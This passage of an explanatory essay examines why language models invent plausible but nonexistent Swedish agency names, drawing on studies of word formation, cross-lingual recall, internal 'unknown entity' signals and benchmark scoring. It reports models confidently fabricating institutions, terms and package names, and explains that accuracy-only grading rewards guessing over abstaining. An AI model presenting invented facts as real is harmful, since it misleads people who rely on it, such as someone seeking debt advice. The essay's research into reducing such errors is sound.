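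People may find such inventions just as hard to spot. Two fluent English speakers rated how well-formed made-up and rare real technical terms seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The made-up terms averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two raters hardly agreed with each other, so their ratings are weak evidence about any particular term.

### A good word for an agency that does not exist

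A Swede who writes *skuldrådgivningskö*, "debt advice queue", has made a valid word that readers understand at once, even if no dictionary contains it. Skuldrådgivningsverket is a valid word in the same sense. A politician could write without error that Sweden ought to set up a *skuldrådgivningsverk*. The chatbot's answer is false only because it presents the agency as one that exists.

Models also coin words in poetry, where the result can count as a success because a new word needs only a meaning, while an agency's name must also refer to a real agency. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of rhymed Greek verse, gives the example of *πυραφί*, "fire-coloured", which a model apparently formed by analogy with *χρυσαφί*, "gold-coloured". The study suggests that strict rhyme requirements pushed capable models to invent words when no ordinary word fitted. Asking for an agency's name may exert a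 similar pressure, though nobody has tested this.

A Swedish agency exists because the state has decided to create it. Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2026:1405* (2026), an ordinance in the Swedish statute book, makes a new body responsible for statistics on international companies from 1 January 2027. The body is called Myndigheten för tillväxt- och transportanalys ("the authority for growth and transport analysis"). A model could have produced that name from ordinary Swedish words years ago, but the institution would have been an invention because the state had not yet created it.

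Such decisions also make real names obsolete. Regeringen's *Bilaga 2 Statliga myndigheter*, the Swedish government's list of state bodies for 2008, states that the emergency planning agency Krisberedskapsmyndigheten would close at the end of that year and its work would pass to Myndigheten för samhällsskydd och beredskap. That agency became Myndigheten för civilt försvar at the start of 2026, according to Regeringen's *Viktigare lagar och förordningar inför årsskiftet 2025/2026*. All three names are equally good Swedish, so a model could not identify the current one from its form.

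Swedish grammar also doesn't limit how many agency names can be formed. The ten modifiers and six heads in the grid give sixty names, and a hundred modifiers would give six hundred. Sweden had 220 state agencies in 2023, according to *Kartläggning av statlig närvaro och service 2024* (2024), a survey by the county administrative boards (Länsstyrelserna). Forming a name requires no registration, whereas Statistics Sweden's *Government Agencies Register Ordinance* (2007) requires the official register to contain each agency's name, address and registration number, and requires an agency that ceases to exist to report the date.

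A model learns about agencies mainly from text that mentions real ones. Hardly anyone writes that Skuldrådgivningsverket does not exist, because nobody has a reason to until a chatbot invents it. The model would have to use the name's absence from the text to infer that there is no such agency. But many real agencies hardly appear either, so a missing name is weak evidence. The second explanation depends on the first, because if every real agency appeared thousands of times, a model could learn that an unfamiliar name is probably false, even if it sounds convincing.

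### Measuring productivity

Linguists had ways to measure productivity long before language models existed. Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, describes three. One counts the different words that a pattern has produced, and another measures how much the pattern contributes to the growth of the whole vocabulary. The third, *potential productivity*, estimates how easily the pattern yields further words:

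P = V(1, C, N) / N(C)

Here C is the pattern, such as agency names in *-verket*, and N is the size of the text collection in words. V(1, C, N) is the number of words that fit the pattern and occur exactly once. N(C) is the number of times words that fit the pattern occur, counting repeats.

Suppose a collection of Swedish text contains 1,000 occurrences of agency names ending in *-verket*. Skatteverket accounts for 600, Trafikverket for 250 and Konsumentverket for 146, and four other names occur once each. P is the number of names that occur once divided by the total occurrences, which is 4/1,000, or 0.004. If more text were added, the next *-verket* name would have roughly a 1 in 250 chance of being one that the collection didn't already contain.

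We can estimate the chance that the next name will be new from the number of names that occur only once. If we remove one of the 1,000 occurrences at random, the other 999 lack that name only if it was one of the four that occur once, which has a 4 in 1,000 chance. The next name someone writes is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being new is about the same.

P is the same Good–Turing estimate as the singleton rate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied to words instead of facts. Either can be high without the other. The hypothesis requires both a fact that the model has not learned and a word-formation pattern that can produce a new name.

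Baayen illustrates the measure with two Dutch patterns. The ending *-ster* forms words for women who do something, such as *verpleegster*, "female nurse", and the prefix *ver-* forms verbs. A collection of 42 million words contained 985 different words formed with *ver-* and only 370 with *-ster*, which makes *ver-* look more productive. But P was 0.031 for *-ster* and 0.001 for *ver-*, which matches the intuition that new words in *-ster* are much easier to think of. In an experiment, people had five minutes to list words with a given ending or prefix, and they came up with many more new words in *-ster* than in *ver-*.

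Nobody has measured P for Swedish agency names. It might be low, because a few very common names such as Skatteverket would make the denominator large. A low value would not refute the hypothesis. Swedish writers know roughly which agencies exist and seldom have a reason to write about ones that don't, but a model can have the pattern without that knowledge.

### What words seen once can show

*On hapax legomena and morphological productivity* (Pierrehumbert and Granell, 2018) separates two meanings of productivity that are often confused. One is how inclined people are to create new words with a pattern. The other is how likely a larger text collection is to contain words of that pattern that a smaller one lacks. The second can be high even if nobody is creating new words, because a larger collection also contains more old but rare words.

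They tested the measure on 133 English prefixes, suffixes and compound parts in a copy of Wikipedia with 1.24 billion words. For each one, they used its more common words to predict how many different words containing it occurred only 2 to 11 times. Words that occurred more than 600 times explained at most 40% of the variation, while the bands of words closest in frequency to the rare ones explained more than 85%. Words that occurred once in small random samples also predicted well, because most of them were rare in Wikipedia as a whole.

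The measure works, but Pierrehumbert and Granell object to the usual explanation of why. Good–Turing assumes that each word has a constant probability of appearing. Linguists who applied it to productivity also assumed that words seen once were mostly made up on the spot. Neither assumption holds for many rare words. *Piquette*, a wine-making term, recurs within a few specialised articles and hardly appears elsewhere. Proper names fit these assumptions even worse. By their count, the ending *-ville* is 17 times as productive as *-shire*, but Wikipedia requires sources, so its editors can have invented few, if any, of those names.

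This is a serious problem for using P to test the hypothesis. A *-verket* name that occurs once in a Swedish collection is most likely a real agency that few people write about. A high P would then mean that Sweden has many obscure agencies, as in the first explanation, rather than that the pattern encourages invention. To measure the inclination to invent, researchers would have to ask models to name agencies and check the answers, or ask people to make up names, as in the Dutch experiment.

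More recently, *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (Baayen, Berg and Mohamed, 2025) has described compounding less as applying a rule and more as improvised "tinkering", the creative reuse of old words to name something new. The choice of words makes sense to the people who make it at the time, but others can't always work out the reason for it. For example, the parts of *hogwash* and *moonshine* no longer reveal much about what the compounds mean.

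To test how far compounds follow general rules, Baayen and colleagues trained a small neural network to produce the form of an English word from a numerical representation of its meaning. It got 92% of the training words right but only 24.7% of the held-out compounds, even though the parts of those compounds had appeared in training. Agency names describe their subject more plainly than *hogwash* does, so they may be easier to predict. Even so, people choose these names, and Sweden's food agency could have been called Matverket or Livsmedelsinspektionen instead. A model can derive a reasonable name from what an agency does, but not reliably the right one.

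However, they also found that in Mandarin, a word's P in a given position tended to be lower when more compounds already contained it there. If the same is true of Swedish heads, the most familiar ones would not be the most open to new combinations. But P measures the words that people write, and it is unclear whether the same limit applies to a model that has to name an agency whose name it has not learned.

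### Invented words in Irish

The best evidence that models invent words in a smaller language comes from translation. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Sheila Castilho and colleagues at Dublin City University had GPT-4 and a smaller version, Mini, translate three English texts into Irish. The texts were two articles, one on wind turbines and one on computer processors, and a talk on synthetic life, about 24,000 tokens in all. The researchers collected the verbs and nouns from the translations that do not exist in Irish and judged whether each followed the rules of Irish grammar and word formation.

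| | GPT-4 | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 21 | 52 |
| Invented words per 1,000 tokens | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| Invented nouns | 15 | 48 |
| Invented nouns that followed Irish rules | 11 | 19 |

Of the 73 invented words, 63 were nouns. GPT-4 translated "benchmarks" as *bhinncheisteanna*, which joins *binn* ("peak") to *ceisteanna* ("questions"). The word makes no sense, but the *h* after the *c* is correct, because Irish often changes the first consonant of the second part of a compound. Mini turned "windmill" into *gaothmhoill*, which is also correctly formed but joins *gaoth* ("wind") to *moill* ("delay"), presumably because *moill* resembles "mill".

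Many of the invented words already had real Irish equivalents. Mini wrote *blaide* for "blades", where the Irish word is *lanna*. GPT-4 wrote *nascáil* for "nacelle", the housing at the top of a wind turbine, which is *naoisil* in Irish. These plausible substitutes resemble an answer that names a made-up debt agency even though Sweden has a real service for people in debt.

The stronger model invented fewer words, but a larger share of its invented nouns followed the rules (73% against 40%). If the same holds for agencies, better models would produce fewer false names, but the remaining ones would be harder to recognise. Two models and 63 nouns are too few to establish this trend. The Greek poems, which came from newer models, only partly fit it. Their invented words followed Greek sound patterns, apart from some English nonsense from Llama models, but GPT-4o invented few words of any kind.

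The Irish study supports the hypothesis about compounds less than its totals suggest, because only seven of the 63 invented nouns were classified as compounds. Most of the others adapted an English word to Irish spelling or added an Irish ending or prefix, as in *fanaithe* for "fans". The study shows that models extend word-formation patterns beyond the words that exist, but they seldom did so by joining two nouns, the pattern behind Skatteverket.

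The researchers also chose conditions likely to produce inventions. In a pilot test, general news articles yielded no invented words, so they used technical texts instead. If a model left an English word in place, they told it to translate the whole text again, including that word, which left it little room to admit that it didn't know a translation. The models are also now old. The most important limitation here is that the instructions told the models to translate everything except named entities, which include agency names, so the experiment didn't test the names this hypothesis is about.

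### Convincing names without compounds

Models also accept false names that do not rely on Swedish or Icelandic compounds. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with 270 programming prompts, many of them about things that do not exist. The models fabricated material in 94% of cases when asked about plausible but nonexistent packages in npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code, and in 87% of cases when asked about nonexistent packages for the language Rust. For ten of the twelve prompts about false npm packages, at least 16 of the 17 models fabricated material.

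Those prompts, like Jung and Gonen's, supplied the false name, but they still make it unlikely that a name must be a closed compound to convince a model. English also has regular patterns for naming public bodies, and the invented "Federal Debt Advice Agency" is as easy to form from separate words as the equally invented Skuldrådgivningsverket is as a compound.

Languages differ in how freely they form compounds. Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde (2025), in *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics*, cite earlier work that found German forms them more freely than English. Their results suggest that this may make compounds harder for a model to interpret. They used BERT, an older language model, to estimate how much each part of a German compound contributes to its meaning, and compared the estimates with human ratings. The best correlation was 0.43 for heads (the main noun in each compound),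 compared with 0.65 in a similar English experiment, though the two sets of compounds were selected differently.

Productive compounding could therefore make invented names somewhat more common in Swedish than in English, but English speakers can encounter them too. English names may also be harder to guess. The name of the Swedish tax agency, Skatteverket, includes the Swedish word for tax, "skatt", whereas "Internal Revenue Service" doesn't mention tax.

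## Third explanation: the model fails to reach or judge what it knows

A model can give a false name despite having learned the right one. Calderon and colleagues found that even large models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored. With smaller languages, a model may also have learned a fact in one language but be unable to produce it in another. When a model has not learned the name, it could abstain, but it may answer anyway if something about the question or the name seems familiar.

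### The same questions in Swedish and English

Kunz asked nine open models 1,293 questions about Sweden, in both Swedish and English. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model. Most of the questions concern hosts of *Sommar i P1*, a radio programme in which a well-known guest tells stories and plays music. The rest concern sports events. For example, one question is what make of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the cycling event Vätternrundan, and the correct answer is a Husqvarna.

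| Model | Correct in Swedish | Correct in English | Correct Swedish answers also correct in English | Correct English answers also correct in Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% | 25.2% | 68.4% | 68.0% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 23.1% | 25.4% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.9% | 21.2% | 58.8% | 55.1% |
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 23.1% | 13.0% | 43.8% | 78.0% |

The best models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly. All but one did better in English, although the difference almost disappeared for the largest. The exception is a version of Llama 3 that AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. It replies in Swedish even to English questions, so its English score is too low and its consistency figures are hard to interpret. For the other models, at most 68 to 69% of the correct answers in one language were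 also correct in the other.

We can work out from these figures that Gemma 3 27B answered about 17% of the questions correctly in both languages, 8% only in Swedish and 8% only in English. It could therefore answer about a third of the questions in at least one language, but a person who asks in just one language gets correct answers to only about a quarter of them.

Language may not account for all of this gap. Models can also give different answers to two wordings of the same question in one language, and Kunz did not measure how often that happened. The scoring is also lenient, since an answer counts as correct if it contains the right words. Llama 3 correctly described Sven-Göran Eriksson as a football coach but wrongly added that he had coached the German national team, and its answer still counted as correct.

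Further training on text in a language can help a model recall some facts about the country but make others harder to recall. AI Sweden trained Llama 3 further on Nordic text. When asked in Swedish, the resulting model correctly answered 134 questions that the original had got wrong, many of them about Swedish actors and television presenters. But it failed on 92 of the 257 questions that the original had got right, including where the Gothenburg half marathon starts, even though people in Sweden are much more likely to write about this than people abroad.

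### Facts learned in one language

Some of Kunz's questions are about people and events with plenty of coverage in English. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts that a model had probably learned in only one language, using Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of twelve languages. One was a German article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Google's Gemini wrote a question from each article, and people checked the questions and their translations. The final test contained 384 questions, each in all twelve languages. None of the languages was Nordic or Baltic.

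The *transfer score* is the share of facts a model got right in the original language that it also got right in a second one. GPT-4o scored highest, at 67%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro at 65%. Four small open models scored between 17% and 40%. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose with size, but mostly up to about 14 billion parameters. A model five times larger than that scored only about seven percentage points higher, even though the larger models knew more facts.

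Facts transferred much better between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over every fact from German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Liu and colleagues had also seen signs of this pattern. A shared script may help little with agencies, though, because their names usually differ between languages.

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints.

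| Hint | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| Use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 70.0% |
| The title of the original article | 75.8% |
| The original article itself | 96.0% |

The name of a language reveals very little about the answer, so the model must already have stored at least some of the facts it recalled with that hint. The last row shows that Gemini could read an article in one language and answer in another, so its difficulty was mostly with recall.

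Strong recent models also read well across languages. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a question and a pair of Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer. The closed models, which included GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned in training, so this experiment doesn't test their memory.

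Unlike the people in these tests, the woman in Sweden who can't pay her bills asks in Swedish, the language of most writing about Swedish debt advice. Poor transfer between languages would affect her only if the model had learned about Swedish debt advice mainly in English, or recalled it more easily in English. That is possible, since most of Kunz's models did slightly better in English even on questions about Sweden. Poor transfer is a bigger problem for a recent immigrant who asks the same question in Hindi.

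### Where the right answer gets lost

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when it answers a factual question correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They built KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and used it to test Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million).

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal state, a long list of numbers for each token, and the state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Wang and colleagues tracked how an answer formed by converting the states from earlier layers into rankings of tokens, as if each of those layers were the last.

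In one example, researchers asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Roughly the first twelve of the model's 32 layers identify what kind of fact the question is about. Around layer 9, the model's internal states for two questions about capitals are still very similar, even if the countries and languages differ, but a question about a country's official language already produces a different state.

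Between layers 12 and 28, the model retrieves the answer, and the English word "Ottawa" rises to the top of the ranking. From about layer 28, the model converts the answer into Chinese. During this conversion, the Chinese word for Toronto overtakes the word for Ottawa, so the model names the wrong city.

When either model answers wrongly, the right answer on average rises in the ranking in the middle layers, then a wrong one overtakes it near the end. English dominates the middle layers of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. BLOOM's training text was more balanced, and its middle layers contain a mixture of languages, mainly those written in the Latin alphabet.

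To test whether the last layers cause errors, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a simple linear formula. They fitted the formula to questions that the model had answered correctly, so that it would carry out the conversion without the mistakes. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2 to 51.7% for BLOOM. This supports their account, but the formula reduced wrong answers by only about 15%. Many of the remaining errors may involve facts that the models had never learned in any language.

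Llama 2 did much worse when the researchers used Google Translate to translate each question into English and the answer back into the original language. Its accuracy fell to 53.9%.

Agency names could easily go wrong at the conversion stage, because a literal translation of "Swedish Enforcement Authority" does not give Kronofogden. But Wang and colleagues did not test public bodies, and Toronto is a real city, so their work shows how a model can lose a right answer but not how it invents a name.

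Both models are also old and small. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tests twelve newer models on the same facts, but again includes no Nordic or Baltic language.

### Institutions from larger countries

A model trained mostly on English text may also answer as if other countries had the same institutions as the United States. It might refer a Swede to a real American body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, or it might take the idea of an American agency and give it a natural Swedish name. For example, because the United States has a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the model might tell a Swede to contact "Konsumentfinansverket", an agency that doesn't exist in Sweden.

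The larger country doesn't have to be English-speaking. Finland has a Swedish-speaking minority, and its social insurance agency, Kela, is called Folkpensionsanstalten in Swedish. Far more Swedish text comes from Sweden than from Finland. A Finn who asks in Swedish about sickness benefit might therefore get the answer Försäkringskassan, Kela's counterpart in Sweden.

The evidence for this is indirect. Kunz cites earlier work in which models post-trained on translated material did well on tests translated from English, but less well on tests originally written in the target language. Such material could teach a model to write about American institutions in fluent Swedish. The English in Llama 2's middle layers is weaker evidence, because a model can represent a fact about Canada in English without confusing Canada with the United States.

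When Ki and colleagues altered the English article so that it contradicted the other one, the models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. If memory works in a similar way, a question in Swedish would favour what the model has learned from Swedish text. The model would then be less likely to name American agencies when answering a Swede, but more likely to name Swedish agencies when answering a Finn who asks in Swedish. None of these experiments counted foreign institutions, so they can't show how common the error is.

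### How a model recognises what it does not know

A model that can't produce the right name can still avoid inventing one if it detects that it lacks the information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals inside Google's Gemma 2 models that seem to detect this. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

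They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at a time. One signal was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. Both signals showed this pattern for all four kinds of name, most clearly in the middle layers. The "unknown" signal was active, for example, for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and for a non-existent film, *20 Angry Men*.

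To find out whether the signals affect what a model does, the researchers changed their strength and asked 100 questions about unknown names.

| Change to the smaller Gemma 2 model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" signal | It declined to answer almost every time |
| Strengthen the "known" signal | It declined slightly less often |
| Remove the "unknown" signal | It declined much less often |

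Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player, and strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The researchers found similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. They had identified the signals in the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the assistant to use a distinction that was already there.

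The signals also affect recall. When the model recognizes a name, the parts of it that retrieve facts attend more to that name, and strengthening the "unknown" signal reduces this attention even for famous names. So if a model wrongly classifies a small Icelandic agency as unknown, it may have more trouble retrieving whatever it has learned about the agency.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining to answer appears to be the default. Signals that lead to a refusal become active whenever a user asks something, and signals of familiarity suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because signals connected with Jordan suppress the refusal. Nothing suppresses it for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, so the model answers that it can't tell. When researchers artificially strengthened the familiarity signals in the question about Batkin, the model named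 a sport seemingly at random. Strengthening the signals for an unknown name did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, so the signals identified so far are only part of the mechanism.

The same model also made a mistake without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the familiarity signals were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently treated its familiarity with Karpathy as a sign that it knew his papers.

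Something similar could happen with the question about debt. The model has read a great deal about Sweden, debt and government agencies, and this familiarity might switch off the refusal even if the model has never learned who gives debt advice. It would then have to name something, and could build Skuldrådgivningsverket by following the usual patterns of Swedish word formation. Nobody has traced this process for a public body, but it would explain how a question that mentions only real things can lead to a false name.

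Familiarity here probably means more than fame. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 study of models' shortcuts, included questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The study concludes that links between a scientist and a particular institution, award, role or field misled the models. For agencies, this suggests that a strong link between debt and some authority would matter more than how well known the authority is.

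*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that models' middle and upper-middle layers encode whether they can answer a question, and that this encoding is similar enough across languages for findings from one to apply to another. A model that can identify questions it can't answer in English may therefore be able to do so in Swedish. The study also proposes ways to improve this ability in languages with little training text.

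### Can familiar parts make a false name seem familiar?

The parts of Skuldrådgivningsverket are ordinary Swedish that a model has processed many times. If its familiarity signals respond to the parts, the whole name might seem familiar even though nobody has used it. This matters most if the woman goes back and asks where the agency has its office. In the first answer, the model writes the name itself, and the signals that Ferrando and colleagues studied appear at the end of a name, too late to stop the model from inventing it.

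Some of their examples count against the idea. The "unknown" signal was active for "Wilson Brown", which combines a familiar first name and surname, and for "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song whose title consists of two ordinary words. Gemma's early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, so the model can respond to the combination as well as to each part.

These are only a few English examples, and agencies may differ from people. Training text is full of obscure people with common names, so a model probably learns that a familiar first name and surname don't make a person well known. Names ending in *-verket* mostly belong to real agencies, so a model might learn to treat such names as real.

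No direct test of this idea has turned up. Researchers could test it by comparing how often the "known" signal activates for well-known agencies, obscure agencies and invented compounds with equally common parts. If it activated more often for the invented names than for the obscure real ones, familiar parts would be a likely reason.

The nearest evidence comes from Jung and Gonen, who measured models' answers rather than their internal signals. They found a weak link between how plausible a name looks and how often models accept it, which fits the idea. But it made little difference whether the words in a name were related in meaning. The correlation was 0.11 on one measure of relatedness and close to zero on another.

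The effect of a question's wording also suggests that models often fail to use what they can recognise. Even a recent model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrongly accepted 6% of invented technical terms when asked whether the terms existed, but 42% when asked what they meant.

More knowledge of a field did not reliably help models reject invented terms. SaulLM, a version of Mistral 7B with extra legal training, accepted 90% of the invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original model. A medical version of Gemma lowered its acceptance rate from the original's 90% to 47%, while a medical version of Mistral did worse than its original. Extra training on Swedish official documents could also help or hurt. It would teach a model about more real agencies, but it might also make invented names like Skuldrådgivningsverket seem more familiar.

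## Fourth explanation: training rewards an answer, and can be changed to reward abstention

A model that lacks the name of the institution that gives free debt advice could still answer "I don't know." The fourth explanation is that developers train and test models in ways that reward a guess more than that answer.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, describe an English example from a lecture by Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher who studies why models hallucinate. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. The name sounds like a public office, though the model may not have presented it as one. Given only four letters, the model could have abstained or asked for more context instead of inventing a name.

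### Why a guess scores better

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. If a model is 30% sure of an agency's name, giving the name has an expected score of 0.3, and even a name with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

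"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks used by well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some invented content 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and finished models, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess.

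Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many false answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. But its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right.

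This argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped any particular chatbot. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can also resist the incentive. They compete on much the same leaderboards, yet on AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed far less often than GPT-5 when it lacked the right answer.

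The singleton-rate theorem does not prevent models from hallucinating less. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a *confidence target*, *t*, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If *q* is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

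q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining when it doesn't. The table gives the expected score for naming an agency at two levels of confidence.

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
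|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

At *t* = 0.75, for example, a name that is 30% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which contains the first version of the proposal, mistakenly gives the penalty at this target as 2. The formula gives 3, and the later version has the correct figure. With a penalty of 2, guessing would be worthwhile above 67% confidence.

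Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Some national exams in India have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Some developers also use them for models. According to Kalai and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on that model, includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a target of 0.5. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the model's instructions. Otherwise, a model that abstains often scores better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains scores better under others, and neither can adjust to the penalty in use.

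In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, again with SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they conflict.

| Model | Share right, no penalty mentioned | The same, with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
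| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if the scoring included a penalty of 1. This reversal happens even if the models aren't told about the penalty. Telling them also helps, because they adapt to it. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the penalty.

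The models did not adapt enough, however. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A person who asks about debt advice is also unlikely to specify a confidence target. The company or municipality that runs the chatbot could put one in its standing instructions, but these results suggest that the model would still guess too often.

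### How often models abstain on questions about public services

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, measured abstention on questions about government. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model turn them into 22,066 questions with expected answers, on subjects such as benefits, taxes and immigration. To make the questions sound natural, they based the phrasing on posts in online forums. They tested eleven models, seven on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

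They measured *factuality* by having a language model split each answer into single claims and check them against the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are both well supported and complete. *Verbosity* is the number of claims in the answer minus the number in the expected answer. They measured *abstention* with a small classifier that detected whether the model had declined to answer. The table shows six of the eleven models.

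| Model | Abstained | Abstained after seeing three example answers | Mean factuality | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38% | 1.52% | 0.873 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82% | 0.815 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.37% | 1.52% | 0.745 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 1.58% | 0.842 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.829 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.810 | 14.2 |

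The eleven models had abstention rates of 0 to 1.37% without examples and 0 to 1.58% with them. Many of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero because the classifier mistook about one in 150 valid answers for an abstention.

Every question had an answer on gov.uk, and most of the models' answers scored well, so a low abstention rate is not a fault in itself. But the quality varied a great deal, and the models almost never abstained even on the minority of questions where their answers had little support in the official text.

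The factuality scores may be too generous. Half of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers scored at least 0.92, which is possible only if the expected answer supports at least 86% of the claims. Yet its answers contained on average almost 17 more claims than the expected ones. Either the model repeated itself a lot, or the judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, accepted claims it should have rejected. However, Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement.

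The larger problem for studying invented institutions is that the benchmark covers only English and one of the best-documented states in the world. Models have probably learned much of gov.uk in training, so abstention is less necessary than it would be for questions about Iceland. We can't tell from the results whether models would abstain more often on those questions. The benchmark also didn't count invented institutions. Majithia and colleagues plan to extend it to other languages and note that gov.uk is also available in Welsh. A Welsh version would be especially useful because it would test models on the same state in a much smaller language.

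### Training a model to say "I don't know"

An early method sorts training questions by whether the model can already answer them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had a model attempt every question. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training text if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. If a model could correctly name the Swedish agency that collects taxes but not the one that inspects estate agents, its training text would contain "Skatteverket. I am sure" and "Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen. I am unsure".

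The trained models, which had 3 to 13 billion parameters, usually became better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test, the largest model scored 69% on this measure in subjects it had trained on, compared with 52% after ordinary fine-tuning. In new subjects, it scored 77%, compared with 67%. There were exceptions, including a smaller model that got worse on one set of new subjects. These scores do not measure how many right answers a model stops giving when it learns to abstain.

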